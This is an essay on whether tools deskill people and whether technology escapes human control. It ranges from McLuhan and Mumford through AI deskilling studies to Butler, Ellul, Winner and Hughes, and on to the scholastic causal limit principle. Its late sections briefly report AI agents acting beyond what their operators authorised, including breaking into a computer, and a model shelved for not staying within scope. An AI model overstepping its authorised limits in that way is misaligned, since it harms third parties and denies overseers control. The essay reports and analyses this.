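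The mistake is easy to understand. Weinberger (2019), in *Tools, senses, and machine learning*, observes that the line fits McLuhan's view of tools as extensions of ourselves, such as the cane a blind person uses to feel the ground. According to a compilation by Kuhns for McLuhan's estate, an anonymous voice even speaks the line on a record that shares its title with McLuhan's book *The Medium Is the Massage*. The sentence also follows an older pattern, and BoffoSocko's *We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us* files it under Winston Churchill's earlier remark about buildings. The words that often precede Culkin's line, "We become what we behold", echo the poet William Blake, whom McLuhan discusses in the chapter on Narcissus.

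Culkin's version is milder than McLuhan's because it allows that tools might shape us for the better. Logan (2019), in *Understanding Humans*, quotes Lewis Mumford, who wrote in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) that for most of history hand tools sharpened the worker's eye, refined his skill and taught him to respect his material. In Mumford's account, the worker might be all-powerful in his dreams, but he had to cut stones no bigger than he could carry. McLuhan knew Mumford's work and cited a later book of his, but McLuhan's word "amputation" leaves little room for tools that make their users more skilled.

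### Determinism and evidence

Jonathan Miller, an English theatre director who had trained as a doctor, published a short, hostile book called *McLuhan* in 1971. He objected that McLuhan's claims about the senses were not properly supported by what was known about perception, and that many of them were too vague to test. McLuhan says, for example, that television made Europeans more visual and Americans less so because the two cultures had started with different balances of the senses. This may be true, but unless someone can measure the balance beforehand, the theory is compatible with a change in either direction or no change at all.

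Raymond Williams, the Welsh critic and cultural historian, attacked McLuhan's account of cause and effect in *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974). He argued that if the medium itself produces the effects, whoever controls it and whatever they broadcast, then there is no point in arguing about who should own a television station, and everything else people call history becomes a mere result of machinery. Williams answered that people had sought and developed television for particular purposes, and that governments and companies had chosen how to organise broadcasting. His objection brings owners, who are almost absent from McLuhan's chapter, back into the discussion. For example, the clock may govern the executive's day, but in many offices someone else decides when that day begins.

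In *McLuhan as Liberator of the Technologically Determined*, lessmad says that whether McLuhan was a determinist depends on what the term means, since everyone is helpless before some larger system at some time, as infants and prisoners are. The title also suggests that McLuhan may have described the trance in order to wake people from it. His *Playboy* interview supports this reading, since he said there that what computers would be programmed to do depended on the nature of future societies, "but that is in our own hands". But he also wrote in *The Gadget Lover* that there is "no way of refusing to comply" with the new balance of senses that television brings. The two statements are compatible only if people can choose which technologies to live with but not what those technologies then do to them. That is still a strong form of determinism, though a narrower one than Williams attacked.

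McLuhan's defenders usually answer requests for evidence by saying that he was not offering theories. He called his aphorisms "probes", meant to provoke discovery. That is a fair description of how he wrote, but it means that a probe cannot count as a finding, and "amputation" is useful only if it leads to claims that others can check.

### A version that can fail

The psychologist Howard Gardner (2025), in *Marshall McLuhan*, imagines an AI that can do every human task at least as well as the most talented people. He expects that people who hand everything over to it will gradually lose some of their abilities or fail to pass them on, although new abilities might appear. Gardner notes that Plato said much the same about writing and memory.

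More exactly, the claim is that after relying on a tool for a while, people do worse without it than they would have if they had never had it. Almost everyone does worse on the day their tool breaks than on the day before, but that shows only that the tool was useful. To find a loss, researchers must compare unaided work after a period of relying on the tool with unaided work done without that reliance.

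Researchers can test McLuhan's claim that a faculty weakens because a device has taken over its work in two ways. They can follow experienced people to see whether their skill declines, or follow learners to see whether the skill forms at all. Both approaches test only this part of his account, not his fixed total of sensation or his medical theory of strain.

### Endoscopists

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how skilled doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies performed without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the same video and point out suspected growths.

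The study took place at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced AI late in 2021 and then used it for a random selection of examinations. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it afterwards, when the doctors had become used to its help. According to Awesome Capital (2025), the two groups together included more than 1,400 examinations.

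The doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small or very large. The difference was slightly larger in an analysis that included patients' age and sex. These matter because older patients and men have more adenomas, so a change in who came to the clinics could have lowered the rate. In that analysis, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before, compared with about 0.73 times when calculated from the raw percentages.

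Still, this was an observational study. Later examinations were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but centres were not assigned to adopt AI or continue without it, so other changes at the end of 2021, possibly a heavier workload, could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that there were several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. Science Media Centre Spain included the comments in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

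It is also uncertain whether the doctors had lost skill or were searching less thoroughly. Three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors used to AI help may search less carefully without it, and might search properly again after a warning. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he attributed the fall partly to overreliance. The researchers' conclusion refers to a negative effect on endoscopists' "behaviour", which covers both possibilities, and the distinction makes no difference to a patient whose growth is missed.

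### Students, programmers and puzzle-solvers

The best-known trial with learners comes from Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across three grades at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four ninety-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum. One group practised without AI, another used GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints but held back the answer. All the students then took a test alone.

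During practice, the students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than those without AI, but they scored 17 per cent lower on the test. The paper, first titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" in practice and so did worse on their own. Because the trial was randomised, a busy term or weaker students choosing the chatbot is much less likely to explain the result.

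Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. This is the closest the evidence comes to McLuhan's numbness, but explaining it does not require a theory of the nervous system. A student who has just finished a page of correct answers has an ordinary reason to think he understands the subject.

The group with the tutor did best in practice, solving 127 per cent more problems correctly than the students without AI. Yet KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that they did no better on the test than students who had practised alone. The tutor's design more or less removed the harm, but it produced no extra learning that the test could detect. The study also covered only one school and a small part of one year's course, and newer models have long since overtaken the one it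 used. A more reliable chatbot might explain things better, but it might also make copying more tempting.

The clearest randomised trial with adults in 2026 involved programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, taken without AI, this half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The programmers with the assistant were not clearly faster on average. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, tended to learn more than those who had it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have learned more because they were more curious.

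That weakness affects most research on how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) partly addresses it with an experiment on logic puzzles. Participants first solved puzzles alone, then could ask for simulated AI help, and finally worked alone again. When asking cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The first phase measured participants' initial ability, which a single test at the end would not have done. Even so, people ask for help when they are stuck, and being stuck may itself predict a poor result later. The researchers therefore describe an association between weaker learning and help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

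A much larger body of evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce a ban on AI, so the researchers looked for a signature of AI use in people's practice records. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among people who had joined in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature tended to do better when AI was not allowed.

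The researchers' explanation is that some programmers use AI in place of practice, while others use it to practise more effectively. Both groups can submit the same program, but only the second group qualifies for a contest that forbids AI. This is plausible, but it does not show that AI helped those who qualified. Selection alone could produce the pattern if they would have improved with almost any method.

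All of these findings come from fairly small numbers of people or short periods, or are inferred from records that weren't designed to measure learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI at work contain millions of observations but no measure of what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. No trial has yet followed people for years, which is how long it would take to see whether a profession loses a skill or keeps it.

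### Go players

Professional players of the board game Go are evidence that relying on a superior tool does not always weaken people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within a few years any professional could train with a program that no human could beat. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021.

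After superhuman programs arrived, the players' decisions became significantly better. The players also made more moves not found in earlier records, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Players are not supposed to consult a program during a tournament game, so tournament games show how well they play unaided, which is needed to test the claim about reliance.

The study has no comparison group, because every professional had access to the programs at about the same time. A Go program also judged the moves, so players who memorised openings from similar programs would score well whether or not they understood them, and a move that is new to human play may be one that a computer suggested at home. But Go games soon reach positions that neither player has studied, so a player who remembers an opening still has to work out how to follow it up. At the very least,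 the professionals did not become helpless. In McLuhan's terms, they kept using the faculty that the programs extended.

### Who makes the first attempt

Whether a tool teaches or harms its user seems to depend on what it leaves the user to do. The tool's strength cannot explain the difference, since the Go program taught its users and is far better at Go than the school chatbot was at mathematics. A professional plays a game first, then goes through it with the program to see where his judgement went wrong. A student who asks GPT Base for a solution has made no attempt that could be corrected. GPT Tutor left students part of the work, and most of the harm disappeared. The programmers who asked for explanations and wrote their own code also fit this pattern, as does Mumford's mason, who decided for himself where to strike.

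The endoscopist is in between, because he keeps looking at the screen while the system marks growths, and he may find an adenoma himself or wait for the machine to find it. Either way, the examination continues as before, and he gets no separate record of what he would have missed. A version that recorded the doctor's findings before showing its own might work more like a training partner, though it might also lengthen the examination. None of these studies varied the order of attempt and answer while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is still a hypothesis based on comparing different tasks and different people, though it would be fairly easy to test.

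People also need a reason to make the attempt. Go professionals and contest programmers know they will soon face an opponent alone. The Turkish students were going to sit a test too, but using the plain chatbot left them thinking they were ready for it. Most offices have no unaided test. A manager who sees only finished work cannot tell an employee who is learning from one who is losing skills, and may well prefer whichever of them is faster.

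Losing a skill is not always bad. Few people regret that they can no longer extract a square root by hand, and Gardner imagines one kind of user who lets an AI do the taxes but not write letters to the children. The loss matters more when the person is supposed to check the tool. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully is less likely to catch the growths that the software misses, and a programmer who never learned a library will struggle to find the mistake in code that an assistant wrote with it. In such cases, losing the skill can mean losing control of the tool, because the person still has the authority to overrule it but no longer knows when to do so.

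This decline can happen even if the tool never improves. If a clinic installs a detection program and never updates it, while its doctors become less careful every year, the program may eventually overtake doctors who were better than it when it arrived. The limit claim does not rule this out, because the program is still as its makers left it.

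## How technology could follow a course nobody chose: Butler, Ellul and Winner

A clinic whose doctors have grown careless can still switch off its detection program. Several writers have thought that a whole society could lose that option without deciding to give it up, even if its machines were no cleverer than their makers. Samuel Butler describes people improving machines a little at a time, as breeders improve cattle, until they can't live without them. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner describe large systems of equipment, experts and organisations that keep growing because each step looks sensible, while people learn to want what the systems supply.

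### Evolution through human hands

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*, which he obtained soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in which one speaker defends Darwin's theory and the other attacks it. On 13 June 1863, The Press published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

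The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals. It traces all machines back to the lever, including the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Plants and animals that suit their surroundings leave more offspring, and Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" has the same effect among machines, because people build more of the machines that serve them well and stop building the rest. His example is the watch, which he traces back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to prefer watches, clocks would die out like the great reptiles and leave only their small descendants.

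Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat us kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had begun. This last step is a trick, because people can be unable to destroy all of something, such as the houses in England, without being slaves to it.

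Butler reworked the letter for *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller in a country whose inhabitants destroyed their machinery after a learned treatise persuaded them to. The narrator translates long extracts from the treatise, which fill the chapters titled *The Machines* in the Standard Ebooks edition. Some Erewhonians say that machines can never be a form of life because they cannot reproduce. The writer replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system. If the bee is part of that system, people may be part of the one that machines have. McLuhan repeated this idea ninety-two years later in his remark about bees and the machine world. Others object that machines do not produce their own kind, since a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble. The writer answers that a steam engine is more like a city than an animal,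 and that each of its parts has its own breeders.

Another objection, which bears more directly on control, is that machines are made only as long as they are useful, so they must always be man's inferiors. The treatise answers that "they serve that they may rule". Read literally, this means that steam engines have a plan, which is part of the joke, but the explanation that follows doesn't require one. Machines cannot fight one another for survival, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to improve his machinery falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. The pressure comes entirely from other people, none of whom needs to want the overall result.

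The treatise also argues that giving machines up becomes harder the longer people use them. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would not return people to their earlier way of life, because there would now be far more of them to feed. The writer reports that some people would accept the rule of the machines, expecting each change to bring better food and clothing at a lower price, and to come so gradually that it alarms nobody. He rejects their view and trusts his countrymen to halt all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. His point about dependence is the best part of the treatise, and it does not depend on the comparison with living things.

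Butler's example of a man who seems to be in charge is an engine driver. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but in practice he stops only at the stations chosen by the people who pay him. The treatise in *Erewhon* (Standard Ebooks text) then asks whether those people are any freer. The narrator leaves out the answer because he found the argument obscure. The omission is unfortunate because those people are the owners. Marx had published an answer five years earlier, when he argued that competition also constrains the manufacturer's choices.

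### Machines as extra limbs

Butler also argued against himself. In *Lucubratio Ebria* (The Press, 29 July 1865), which he presents as the product of a late glass of whisky, he calls it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He argues that a machine is a limb that people have added to their bodies by forethought. A spade lengthens the arm, a pocket-book holds the memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. Man, he writes, is a "machinate mammal" who differs from other animals mainly in being able to take his limbs off. Kapp published his theory of organ projection twelve years later.

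If a machine is only my limb, it can no more rule me than my leg can. But people can still struggle over control of machines, since some have many more of these limbs than others. Butler noticed that a rich man, unlike a poor one, could attach a steamship to himself and go to England whenever he liked, and he called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. A railway is a limb of its passengers only during the journey, and its shareholders have a better claim to it.

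In *Erewhon* a second philosopher makes this case in reply to the treatise, but loses the argument. Even he fears that, because machines make life easier for people of weak physique, the human body might eventually become a useless remnant, with nothing left of the man but "soul and mechanism". So although he favours machines, he accepts that people could become unable to manage without them.

Readers have never been quite sure how seriously to take this. In the prefaces to *Erewhon*, Butler denies that he meant to ridicule Darwin and says that the idea in his second article led him to a theory of life that he still believed in 1901. He also hints that the chapters on machines show how an author can misuse analogy, and that he had a particular book in mind, probably Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He knew, at any rate, that a resemblance between an engine and an animal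 proves very little.

### When the breeder stays in charge

Selection by usefulness is a kind of breeding. Darwin opened the *Origin* with pigeon and cattle breeders before turning to natural selection, which is a problem for the limit claim because it has no breeder. But breeding is normally an example of human control, as with the horses farmers have bred for thousands of years. People have even more control over machines, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to be born, whereas an engineer can think of one or borrow it from a completely different machine.

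A breeder stays in charge as long as he can see the trait he is selecting and can stop without serious loss. The pigeon fancier meets both conditions. He breeds fantails because he likes how they look, and he can sell the birds if he gets bored.

Competition can remove the second condition. Suppose a dairy farmer's neighbours switch to cows that give twice as much milk, and the price of milk falls. He must switch too or sell the farm, even if every farmer in the district preferred the old breed. Each farmer chose his own cows without choosing the price that resulted. Dependence has a similar effect on a larger scale. A country that lives on wheat cannot stop growing it, but it can still decide which varieties to grow, and so keeps a good deal of control over what wheat becomes.

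Breeders can also select traits without noticing. Darwin reported that white cats with blue eyes were generally deaf and that hairless dogs had bad teeth, and warned that anyone who selects one trait will almost certainly change others unintentionally. Buyers who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs with breathing trouble. Machines can acquire unwanted traits in the same way when buyers pay for the traits they can measure and don't check the others.

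Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for what happens when people keep their best animals each year with no thought of altering the breed, but alter it considerably over several generations. Butler's machines develop in the same way. Each choice people make about them is deliberate, but nobody chooses the long-run direction. Nobody is in a position to end the use of steam power, even though any driver can stop his own engine.

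This weakens Shahghasemi's argument from the history of technology. People can adapt to a machine without controlling it, as a horse adapts to its harness. To show that people kept control, he would have to show that they could have refused the technology or redirected it without intolerable hardship. That was possible for some inventions. Shahghasemi also calls the present alarm about AI a "silly season", a phrase he takes from the media scholar Martin Lister and colleagues. But in the passage he quotes, they also complain that scholars stop asking about a technology altogether once the inflated claims have passed. The kind of change Butler described would take place during those quiet years.

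### Technique without a master

Jacques Ellul taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He wrote *La Technique* between 1952 and 1954, and it appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society* (Crabtree, 2022). He uses "technique" to mean any method that people have worked out rationally to get a result as efficiently as possible, which includes far more than machinery. AU Press' *Technique and Control* lists military supply, propaganda, advertising and teaching methods among Ellul's examples. He thought that new ways of organising people mostly came before the machines of the Industrial Revolution and mattered more.

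In Ellul's account, a technician analyses a problem, compares the available methods by their cost and chance of success, and recommends the best one to a superior. This procedure doesn't require anyone to be greedy or even ambitious. Once the technician has shown that one method works better, a manager who prefers another has to justify it, and "we have always done it this way" no longer counts as a reason. Ellul concluded that the comparison more or less settles the choice. He called technique autonomous because, in his view, moral, religious and political objections no longer determined which methods people adopted. Such objections often did in medieval Europe, where the Church judged new methods by religious standards and guilds forbade their members to use inventions that were already available.

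Ellul also called technique self-augmenting. Thousands of people make small improvements, most of them anonymously, and an advance in one field leads to advances in others, as the joint-stock company did for banking, manufacturing and transport. Techniques also cause problems that call for further techniques. Cars led to traffic lights, breathalysers and parking meters, each a reasonable response to the latest problem. He thought that within a given civilisation this growth was irreversible and tended to speed up.

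Shahghasemi found these two properties missing from AI, but he looked for them in individual AI systems. Ellul was writing about technique as a whole, which includes the engineers. A program that needs people to improve it is not evidence against Ellul, because he says technique grows through people improving it.

Ellul's account also has problems. He attributes the sudden spread of technique in the nineteenth century to accumulated experience, a growing population, a flexible economy and the weakening of older institutions, including the enclosure of common land, which drove peasants into the towns. If he is right, technique depended on society at least once. That is hard to reconcile with his later claim in *The Technological System*, which AU Press quotes from the 1980 translation, that technology "maps its own route". Calling a method "efficient" is also incomplete until someone says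 what the method is for and which costs count. For example, McCormick's moulding machines were an efficient way to break a union, although they were poor at making castings.

The German philosopher Günther Anders gave a different reason why makers might lose control of what they make. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), he argued that our ability to make things has outgrown our ability to imagine what they will do. His main example was the atomic bomb. A person can mourn one death, perhaps ten, but a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, more than anyone can picture or mourn in proportion. Anders later contrasted this with the position of ordinary utopians, who imagine more than they can produce. He had also noticed that people could feel embarrassed at being less well made than their products. An acquaintance who went with him to an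 exhibition of machinery hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of such clumsy instruments.

Anders thinks the makers go on because the result isn't real to them, not because anything forces them to. This describes well how people can do terrible things at a distance, but it doesn't show that they are helpless. People regularly act on quantities they cannot picture. Insurers do so routinely, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because scientists had measured the fallout. When people can't imagine a result, calculating it is sometimes enough, provided that someone does the calculation and the people in charge want to know the answer.

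### Finding a use for the generators

Langdon Winner, who told the story of McCormick's machines, had already asked in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how technology could seem out of control when people make every part of it. One of his answers is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Instead of looking for tools to suit a purpose, an organisation that already has expensive equipment and skilled staff looks for purposes that will keep them busy. Winner describes large systems that try to control their markets, influence the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, search for a new mission when the old one runs out, and promote the needs they serve.

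Electricity supply shows how this happens without anyone meaning harm. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882 to sell light. People want light mainly in the evening, and electricity is hard to store, so a lighting company needs enough generators for the darkest winter evening, and most of them sit idle at noon. Engineers measure the problem with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A company with a peak of 10,000 kilowatts and an average of 3,000 has a load factor of 30 per cent. It pays the same interest on its generators whether they run or not. If it sells another 3,000 kilowatts on average, all outside the evening peak, it doubles its sales and halves the fixed cost of each unit without buying more generators.

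So the electric companies looked for daytime customers. In Chicago, Samuel Insull signed up the streetcar lines and offered lower rates to businesses that used power off-peak. Utilities also encouraged households to buy electric irons, cookers and refrigerators, though few of these households had wanted an electric iron in 1890. The companies had started by meeting a demand for light, but were now encouraging new demand to keep their generators in use. Within two generations, builders had stopped including cold larders, ice deliveries had ended, and a long power cut had become an emergency.

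It is less clear that anyone lost control. Electric irons are better than irons heated on a stove, and most people who bought one were glad of it. Reverse adaptation is a problem only if people would have chosen differently had they been freer to choose, which is hard to establish once their wants have changed along with the equipment. Their dependence on the equipment is easier to show. Winner suggested that people should sometimes deliberately disconnect from a system for a limited time to find out what they really need it for. His proposal is much milder than the Erewhonians' and could be tried, though perhaps not where disconnection would endanger people, as in a hospital.

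### Choosing between designs

While Winner was writing about systems beyond anyone's control, other scholars began studying how particular inventions took shape, and found that people had argued over them at every stage. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out this approach, the social construction of technology, in a 1984 article on facts and artefacts. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and danger of the high-wheeled "ordinary" of the 1870s, while many women and older riders thought it unsafe. In hindsight it looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle, but engineers had no single scale on which to improve it, because these groups judged it so differently.

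The air-filled tyre has a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air tyres started winning. After that everyone wanted one, mainly for speed. Pinch and Bijker argued that a design becomes fixed when the groups that matter stop disagreeing about it, and that historians are wrong to say it won because it was best.

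*The Social Shaping of Technology*, a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, extends the argument to households and factories. In one chapter the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asks why American refrigerators hum. In the 1920s manufacturers could choose between an electric compressor, which hums, and a silent gas-powered design with no moving parts. Both worked, but large companies such as General Electric invested in the electric version. General Electric also sold equipment to power companies, which would gain from an appliance that drew current day and night. The gas refrigerator's makers never had comparable resources.

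This is a difficulty for Ellul, because if technique selected the one best means by itself, the outcome should not have depended on which company had more money. Yet the same chapter partly supports Winner, because the electric refrigerator had such powerful backers only because the electricity system needed more demand for electricity. The choice between designs was open, but no group in Cowan's history was deciding whether to have refrigerators at all, and nobody was ever really asked whether to mechanise the kitchen.

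Winner made a related criticism of the constructionists about twenty-five years ago, in an essay that the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Winner granted that their methods are good for reconstructing past choices, but thought them "distinctly impotent" for dealing with current matters. He also pointed out that almost everyone outside the universities still believed that people must scramble to keep up with technology. Zachary thinks nothing fundamental has changed since.

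### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two sides in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electricity supply in several countries. He argued that large systems acquire momentum but do not become autonomous. As a system grows, investors put money into it, engineers build careers on it, universities teach it, and laws and standards are built around it. The people involved then have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system gains more influence over society as it ages.

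His comparison of cities supports the first half of this. Chicago and Berlin built large, centralised networks. The physics was the same in London, and so were some of the engineers, but its many local authorities guarded their powers. Just before the First World War, the city had about sixty-five separate electricity utilities and ten different frequencies. The technology did not require this arrangement, and undoing it was expensive. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid with a standard frequency. Utilities that had used another frequency had to convert or replace equipment, including the motors in their customers' factories.

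Momentum explains the evidence better than either of the stronger theories. It accounts for the arguments over the bicycle, which was a young technology with little money tied up in it, and for the near impossibility of giving up electricity a century after Pearl Street. It also implies that how much control people have over a technology depends on when they act. They can steer a system most easily when it is new, but that is also when they know least about what it will do to them.

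### Competition and choice in the AI industry

Public discussion of AI is mostly determinist. Zachary's example is an October 2025 video lecture by the American senator Bernie Sanders, who assumed that AI would transform the world and asked how people should adapt. Zachary observes that computer scientists talk in much the same way, and that such talk has effects of its own. A belief that someone will build a technology anyway can be enough to get it built. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build a bomb before Germany did, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

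The AI companies are in a similar position to the dairy farmers. A company that stops to make its system safer may lose customers and staff to one that carries on. This pressure has changed at least one written commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Money already invested adds momentum of the kind Hughes described. The owner of a data centre full of idle chips has the same reason to look for new uses as Insull had with an idle generator.

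But companies did pause or delay some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably kept within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Meta also delayed a model over safety concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

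If technique chose for itself, as Ellul thought, companies would not have made these decisions, or would have been ruined by them. The decisions show that an owner can still stop its own system, at some loss to itself, when it has a strong enough reason. They are weaker evidence that the whole industry could stop, because the training pauses of the summer lasted weeks and companies made them one at a time. Some of the executives involved have called for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that they do not think any one of them can set its pace.

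In 2026, AI agents built by more than one leading company did things their operators had not authorised, according to the companies themselves. Shahghasemi's claim that AI stays within the intentions and constraints of its creators is therefore false in its plain sense, because the agents broke limits their creators had set. He could reply that the agents had no purposes except those that training had given them. That may well be true, but the owner of a computer that an agent has broken into is harmed either way. Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, just as breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

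## The argument that a cause cannot produce more than it contains

An AI agent that breaks its operators' limits does something they never intended, but often nothing they could not have done themselves, and a flat-faced dog is no cleverer than its breeder. Someone who shares all of Butler's and Winner's fears about losing control can therefore still hold the limit claim. The oldest reason for holding it is a general principle about causes, which philosophers used for centuries before they had computers to apply it to. Applied to tools, the argument runs:

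1. An effect gets whatever it has from its cause.
2. A cause cannot give what it does not have.
3. The people who make a machine are the cause of its intelligence.
4. Therefore a machine cannot have more intelligence than the people who made it.

The second premise is a maxim of the scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities and their successors: *nemo dat quod non habet*, "nobody gives what he does not have". Lawyers still apply it to property, where it usually works well. Someone who buys a stolen horse does not become its owner, because the thief had no ownership to pass on.

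### Descartes on causes

René Descartes gave the principle its best-known form in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). He thought it evident that an effect can never have more reality than its "efficient and total cause", since any surplus would have come from nothing. The efficient cause is whatever produces the effect, such as the die that stamps a coin from a sheet of metal. *Containment, Eminent versus Formal* (Schmaltz and Nolan, 2016) notes that Descartes elsewhere called the principle an "axiom or common notion". It also places his views on causation against the background of Aristotle's, which dominated scholastic philosophy in his day.

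Descartes knew that a cause need not resemble its effect, so he allowed a cause to contain a property either "formally" or "eminently". A glossary at Early Modern Texts explains that something has intelligence formally if it is intelligent in the straightforward sense, and eminently if it has intelligence in some higher form instead. God has no body and so cannot be hot or hard, but a theologian could say that he contains heat and hardness eminently and can therefore create a hot stone.

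Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite and perfect being. He thought that an idea needs a cause with at least as much reality as the idea represents, and since he was finite and full of doubts, this idea must have come from a being that really is infinite. In *First Objections (Caterus) and Descartes's replies*, the Dutch theologian Caterus restates this step in his own words, and Descartes's reply is as close as he comes to applying the principle to tools. If someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, he says, we can ask where the intricacy came from. The person may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics, or have a mind subtle enough to invent it unaided. But Descartes is discussing the design in the engineer's head, and he does not ask whether the finished machine could do something the engineer could not.

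His scale of reality would not support the limit claim much in any case. It has God at the top, then finite substances such as minds and stones, then their "modes", properties like shape that cannot exist on their own. A programmer and a computer are both finite substances, and skill at chess is only a mode of whichever has it. Descartes says a mind, which has no shape, may still contain shape eminently, because shape is a mode and the mind is a substance. By the same reasoning, a programmer who plays chess badly might eminently contain the skill of a champion.

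Descartes did think that machines could never reason, but his argument was different. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he wrote that reason is a universal instrument that can be used in every situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action and could never have enough of these to deal with everything that happens in life. He applied the same argument to animals, which he regarded as machines made by God, so he did not think the limit came from any lack in the maker.

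### Poe and Lovelace

Two nineteenth-century writers raised similar doubts about particular machines without relying on Descartes's principle. In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel was touring America with an automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen had built in 1769. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a cabinet full of clockwork and beat most people at chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe argued that a human mind must be directing the machine.

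Edgar Allan Poe compared the chess-playing automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so an inventor can arrange wheels to carry out the steps. But in chess no move follows necessarily from the last, and Poe wrote that even if the automaton's own moves were fixed in advance, the will of its opponent would keep interrupting them. He concluded that one could prove the presence of a mind "a priori", without opening the box.

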